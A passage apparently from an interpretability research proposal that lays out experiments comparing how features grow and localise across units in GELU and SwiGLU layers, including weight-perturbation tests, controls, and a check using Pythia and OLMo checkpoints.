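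Changing the initial weights would provide a stronger test than watching them grow. Take two units that start at 0.010 and 0.008 along a feature's direction, and repeat the run with the second unit raised to 0.0125. The toy equations predict the second unit's strength relative to the first when the larger one reaches 1:

| | Second unit starts at 0.008 | Second unit starts at 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|
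| Linear growth, as expected for GELU | 0.8 times | 1.25 times |
| Quadratic growth, as expected for SwiGLU | 0.04 times | 20 times |

A small change to one unit should move the whole feature in the gated layer but adjust only that unit's share in the GELU layer. Halving all the initial weights should roughly double the length of the first plateau in the gated model but barely lengthen it in the GELU model.

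Repeating the measurements on the untrained models, and on random directions instead of the chosen features, would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture alone. Researchers could then introduce ordinary initial weights, AdamW and weight decay one at a time. If the gated model's features were localised under plain gradient descent but distributed under AdamW, the theory would hold in its own setting but predict poorly where ordinary language models store features.

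A first look using public models would take less compute. The Pythia models, which use GELU units, and OLMo, which uses gated units, both come with checkpoints from pre-training. Because they differ in their data and much else, comparing their final spreads would provide little evidence, but the shapes of the growth curves within each model could show whether strong units keep their relative lead or extend it.
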